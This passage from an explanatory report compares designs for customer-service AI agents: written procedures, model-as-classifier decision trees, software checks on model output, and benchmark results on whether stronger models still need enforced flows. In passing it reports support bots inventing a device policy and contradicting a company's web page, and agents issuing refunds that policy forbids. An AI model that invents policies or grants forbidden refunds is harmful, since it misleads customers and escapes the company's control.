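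An agent that has the whole procedure in its instructions and no software rules costs the least to build, but nothing guarantees that it will follow the procedure.

The design closest to the old bots uses the language model only to classify. In Gao, Ding and Sun's *SemTree* (2026), a model answers narrow questions with yes, no or unknown, and a decision tree turns the answers into a decision. On 8,276 test cases about whether a written rule applied to someone's situation, the tree was right 67.7% of the time after an average of three questions, compared with 68.2% when the same model decided directly. A company using the tree would therefore lose almost no accuracy on cases like these, and it could see which answer led to a wrong decision.

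But the tree had to be built for the model that used it. When this model used a tree built for an older one, accuracy fell to 47.9%. The two models answered the same questions very differently. On one question, asked about 5,243 cases, the old model answered yes 199 times and the new one 2,156 times. Building a new tree from the new model's answers brought accuracy back to 64.4%, and a further round of questions raised it to 67.7%. A company that rents its model from a supplier would need to repeat this work whenever the supplier replaced the model.

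Companies can also mix the designs. The model can write the sentence around a figure while software inserts the figure, so the model can't turn a $38 charge into an $83 one. Handschuh and colleagues also advise that software accept a model's reading of a document only with evidence that rules can check, such as a word-for-word quotation from the document, however confident the model is. This check would have caught the one-device policy that Cursor's support model invented, but not the error in the bank's 96-hour example, where the agent draws the wrong conclusion from a real sentence.

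### Whether written flows stay useful as models improve

Dennis and colleagues think that models may no longer need software to lead them through a procedure, and several results support this. Qwen3-235B rose from 38% to 80% on the purchasing project when it reasoned before each reply. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed all 32 of its projects when it reasoned, with no checklist or blocking. In the debt-collection test, the large untrained model did nearly as well as the small trained one. Every branch also has to be maintained, and a controller can cause a capable model to make mistakes.

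*AgentOrch* (2026) compared two agent designs. In the first, a model wrote a complete workflow before it saw the details of a case, and software then ran the workflow without the model. In the second, the model decided each step as it went. The second design was more accurate for every model tested.

Even with an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, a company that handles 10,000 chats a day would have 100 failures a day. If some of those failures are refunds the policy forbids, a rule in the refund tool stops them at little cost. The rule doesn't hinder a better model, because it takes effect only when a model attempts a forbidden refund. Small models also benefit more from a written flow, and companies have reasons to use small models, including lower cost, faster replies on the telephone and laws on customers' data.

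Some of the disagreement comes from using "written flow" for both the text of a procedure and the software that enforces it. Better models still need the text, because they can't work out from general knowledge whether a phone company refunds late fees. Zhang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 32 of its projects when it was told that each step should happen only once, but 16 when that sentence was left out.

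Whether software should enforce a rule depends on what the rule requires. Code can determine exactly from a company's records whether a bill is more than 60 days old, so the company gains nothing by leaving that check to a model. Deciding whether a customer has understood the terms of a new contract takes judgement, and software that enforces its own guess can do worse than no software. A program could check 8 of the 35 rules in the debt-collection procedure, which suggests that many companies will have more rules that require judgement than rules that code can check.

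In *AgentOrch*, the accuracy gap between workflows written in advance and decisions made along the way shrank to about 8 percentage points with the newest model, Claude Opus 5T. Better models may also make written flows faster to produce. For JourneyBench, a model drafted ten procedures in under an hour, a job that would have taken experts weeks. But five call-centre employees then reviewed each one, and all five agreed on only four.

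*τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can build a whole customer-facing agent for a client company played by another model. Its designers made sure that every rule was either in the company's documents or known to the client, and that the documents didn't contradict each other. Real companies don't always provide such consistent information. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada's bot contradicted its web page.
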